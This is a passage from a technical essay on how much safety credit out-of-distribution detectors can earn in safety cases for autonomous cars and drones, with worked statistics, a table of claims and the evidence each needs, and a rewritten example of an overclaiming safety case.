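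A familiar input can be unsafe if the developers forgot to specify how the system should respond to it. Suppose the training images for a car include many people directing traffic, all labelled as pedestrians, and nobody specified that the car must obey them. When one of them signals the car to stop, the image is familiar and the model labels the person a pedestrian, as it was trained to, but the car drives on. Hodge and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intended and what they specified. A better detector would not close this gap, because it would compare the input with the same incomplete data.

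They also criticise the use of metrics as a guarantee of safety. A component that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the other 1%. Whether those errors matter depends on the rest of the system. If a radar independently stops the car for the same obstacles, an alarm the detector misses may do no harm. In a cheaper car without the radar, the same detector with the same miss rate could be the only protection. According to Hodge and colleagues, most research on out-of-distribution detection examines the effect on the machine-learning component but not on the whole system.

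A measurable requirement, such as a stated false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, is better than asking for "a robust OOD detector", but it still doesn't specify which inputs it applies to. A detector could meet it on photographs of plants and fail on road signs. The requirement also has to specify which inputs count as positives, how soon the alarm must come, and what the system does next.

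### Five claims, from weak to strong

What a developer can claim depends on the available evidence. Each claim in this table is harder to support than the one above it:

| Claim about the detector | Evidence needed | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| It finds data gaps during development | Engineers confirm that flagged examples reveal real gaps | Adds tests where the gaps are |
| It reveals drift that should reopen the safety case | A baseline, a limit fixed in advance, and trials with known drift | Adds tests after a drift |
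| It catches some failures | Failures caught in time, and a measured cost of false alarms | Removes none |
| It enforces a measurable ODD limit at a known rate | Sensor errors, response time, and model performance inside the limit | Removes model tests beyond the limit, if the fallback is safe there |
| It catches unknown hazards at a rate that replaces testing | A detection rate for the hazards met in service, and a fallback that works in time | Removes tests for those hazards |

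The claim that a detector can find data gaps is modest because people check the results. Hodge and colleagues describe developers using detectors to look for areas that the data cover poorly, then collecting more data or restricting the ODD. A false alarm at this stage wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time.

A lack of alarms is much weaker evidence. For AI tools that aviation organisations use, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but does need it if a safety-related activity relies on unverified outputs. By that reasoning, a developer may use an unproven detector to search for gaps, but not to certify that none remain. Wrong labels in the training data clearly reduced performance in a test of 20 detection methods that Hodge and colleagues cite, and many of the methods could not tell misclassified familiar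 images from novel ones.

Detecting drift is easier than detecting individual hazards because the developer can combine many inputs. Drift can be sudden, as when the lights fail in a warehouse, or slow, as when crops grow around a farm robot. Suppose a detector normally flags 2% of images, and engineers review 10,000 independent images a week. The weekly share of flagged images has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, so they might set the limit for that share three standard errors above the baseline, at 2.42%.

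A new condition makes up 1% of images. If the detector flags half of those images, the overall share of flagged images rises to about 2.48% and crosses the limit in most weeks. If it flags only a tenth of them, the share rises to 2.08% and crosses the limit in fewer than one week in a hundred. The detector can therefore reveal the drift even if it misses half of the unusual images, but not if it rarely flags them.

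EASA asks companies to define such thresholds and evaluation periods in preparation for service. This matters because a developer who chooses a threshold after seeing the data can always choose one that the data do not cross. Crossing the threshold must also have consequences. Hodge and colleagues say that a shift in the data may require retraining the model, and that developers must then return to the system specification and update the ODD and the safety case.

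If a developer claims only that the detector catches some failures, they enter a detection rate of zero in the risk calculation. As in the worked example, the system can then meet its target only if very few inputs are out of scope. Otherwise, the developer has to extend the tests, improve the model or restrict where the system operates.

Even to make this claim, the developer must measure the harm the detector might do, as when SMIRK's autoencoder rejected the construction worker. The developer can do this by testing the detector on inputs that the system is supposed to handle.

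The claim that a detector enforces a measurable limit is the weakest that can receive numerical credit, as the GPS check did. For example, suppose a drone's network is approved up to a height of 50 metres, and height measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 metres. An alarm set at a measured 50 metres will catch a drone at 51 metres only 69% of the time. To catch at least 99% of readings taken at or above 50 metres, the developer has to set the alarm at about 45.3 metres and give up most of the last five metres of the permitted range.

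The developer also has to measure how well the model works inside the limit, as Torens and colleagues did. This is separate from measuring how often the monitor detects that the drone has left the ODD.

Limits of this kind cover only what engineers can specify. Dario and colleagues point out that developers often use machine learning because nobody can specify the operating domain well. They also note that a system's limits do not always match the limits that matter for its model.

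A developer who claims that detection replaces testing for unknown hazards has to support all five premises of the argument and show that the detection rate applies to the hazards the system will meet. Tests with independently collected novelties and audits of accepted inputs can provide some of the evidence if the developer shows that the sample represents future service. For quantitative safety assessments, EASA expects performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of how often the component fails. A benchmark result is conservative only if novelties on the road are no harder to detect than those in the benchmark. Hodge and colleagues add that neural networks lack the theoretical guarantees needed for certification, and that few researchers have worked on verifying detectors in safety-critical domains.

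### Reviewing and rewriting an overclaim

Here is an invented passage from a safety case for a car that drives itself in towns at up to 50 km/h:

> Our out-of-distribution detector recognises 95% of unfamiliar objects. The car will therefore detect hazards that testing did not cover and stop safely. We do not need to test it with other rare objects.

Every sentence depends on something that the passage leaves out. A reviewer should ask:

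1. Which objects did the developer test, who chose them, and how many different kinds were there?
2. Is 95% the share of unfamiliar images that the detector flagged, or the share of familiar images that it accepted?
3. What was the false alarm rate at the same threshold, and does the car use that threshold?
4. Had the detector, or a pretrained model inside it, received names or images of the test objects?
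5. What share of the model's dangerous errors does the detector flag, including errors on familiar objects?
6. How often will the car meet conditions that testing did not cover, and where does that estimate come from?
7. How far away was each object when the alarm came, and did the car stop before reaching it?
8. Is stopping safe in the places where alarms occur, including false ones?
9. How will engineers find hazards that raise no alarm?
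10. Which changes to the car, the model or the roads would make the developer withdraw the claim?

EASA (2026) offers aviation authorities a list with a similar purpose. Its questions include whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, what the system should not be used for, and whether the expected human role is realistic. The agency also suggests that authorities decide which evidence they can review themselves and which may need independent assessment. A detector's test objects are a good candidate for independent assessment because the developer's choice of them largely determines the result.

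Suppose the developer answers that the detector flagged 1,140 of 1,200 test photographs, which showed 12 kinds of object and were all taken from within 20 metres. The car in the earlier time budget needs 23.5 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so an alarm at 20 metres would come too late.

The reviewer therefore asks for a driving test, with one run for each of the twelve kinds of object. The car stops in time for nine. Even if the developer had drawn the twelve kinds at random from everything the car might meet, this result would show only that the timely detection rate is above 47%, with 95% confidence. The developer chose the objects from a props store, so the test does not support even the 47% figure for the road.

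The other answers are better. The car brakes needlessly about once in 200 hours of ordinary driving, and trials in traffic found this acceptable. The risk calculation meets its target with no credit for the detector, because the car operates only on mapped streets, in daylight and dry weather, and the tests represent those conditions well. Engineers also review a random sample of images that raised no alarm. The developer can now write:

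> The car meets its risk target within its operational design domain without relying on the out-of-distribution detector. In track tests at 50 km/h, the detector stopped the car in time for nine of twelve kinds of unfamiliar object, and we do not know its detection rate for other kinds. We keep it as an additional safeguard, and we will reopen this safety case if our monthly review of alarms and randomly chosen unflagged images finds a hazard that our tests do not represent.

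The new passage contains a less impressive number, but a reviewer can check every part of it. The safety argument also now depends on the passage's first sentence, which estimates how often the car meets untested conditions. If that estimate turned out to be too low, the developer could not use the detector to argue that the car still met the target, and would have to test more or restrict the car further.

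If the calculation had missed its target without the detector, the car would have needed a narrower ODD, a better model or a different safeguard before anyone could honestly write that first sentence.

### When to accept a detector without a detection rate

Rejecting every detector with an unknown detection rate would be a mistake. If the only alternative is the same car without a detector, even a poor one may prevent some accidents. Waiting for a reliable estimate of that rate before deployment could also delay it indefinitely, since much of the evidence comes from cars in service.

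Aviation software shows that a missing failure rate need not disqualify a component. EASA notes that engineers do not normally quantify the reliability of software. They rely on a disciplined development process to reduce errors, and on the system's architecture to limit the effect of those that remain. The comparison with a novelty detector is limited, because engineers can test ordinary software against its requirements, but nobody can write a full list of the inputs that the detector should flag.

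The developer can calculate how good the detector has to be to do more good than harm. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that are novel, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false alarm rate. Let $b$ be the average harm that an alarm on a novel input prevents, and $c$ the average harm that a false alarm causes. The detector reduces harm overall if

$$d > \frac{(1-q)\,a\,c}{q\,b}$$

Suppose one input in a thousand is novel and the false alarm rate is also one in a thousand. If the car responds to an alarm by slowing down gently, a false alarm might cause a hundredth of the harm that a genuine one prevents, so the detector has to catch only 1% of novel inputs to be worthwhile. If the car brakes hard and a false alarm causes half the harm that a genuine one prevents, the detector has to catch 50%. The case for an unquantified detector is therefore much better when the fallback is mild. The average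 harm that a genuine alarm prevents, $b$, can be far smaller than the harm of a crash because it includes alarms on harmless novelties, which prevent nothing.

If the developer cannot estimate these harms, the detector can run silently at first. It scores every input but does not control the car, so it can't cause needless braking, though it also protects nobody during the trial. EASA recommends recording for as long as an AI system operates, in enough detail to reconstruct its inputs and outputs around any deviation from expected behaviour. Such records let engineers look for hazards the detector missed as well as those it flagged.

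All of this assumes that the car would drive in the same places without the detector. A developer may instead use the detector to justify driving in conditions that the safety case would have excluded. Suppose the detector catches 40% of novel hazards, and the developer relies on it to let the car drive on additional roads, which doubles the number of novel hazards it meets. For every 100 the car met before, it now meets 200 and the detector misses 120, so the car meets 20% more novel hazards without warning than it did with no detector.
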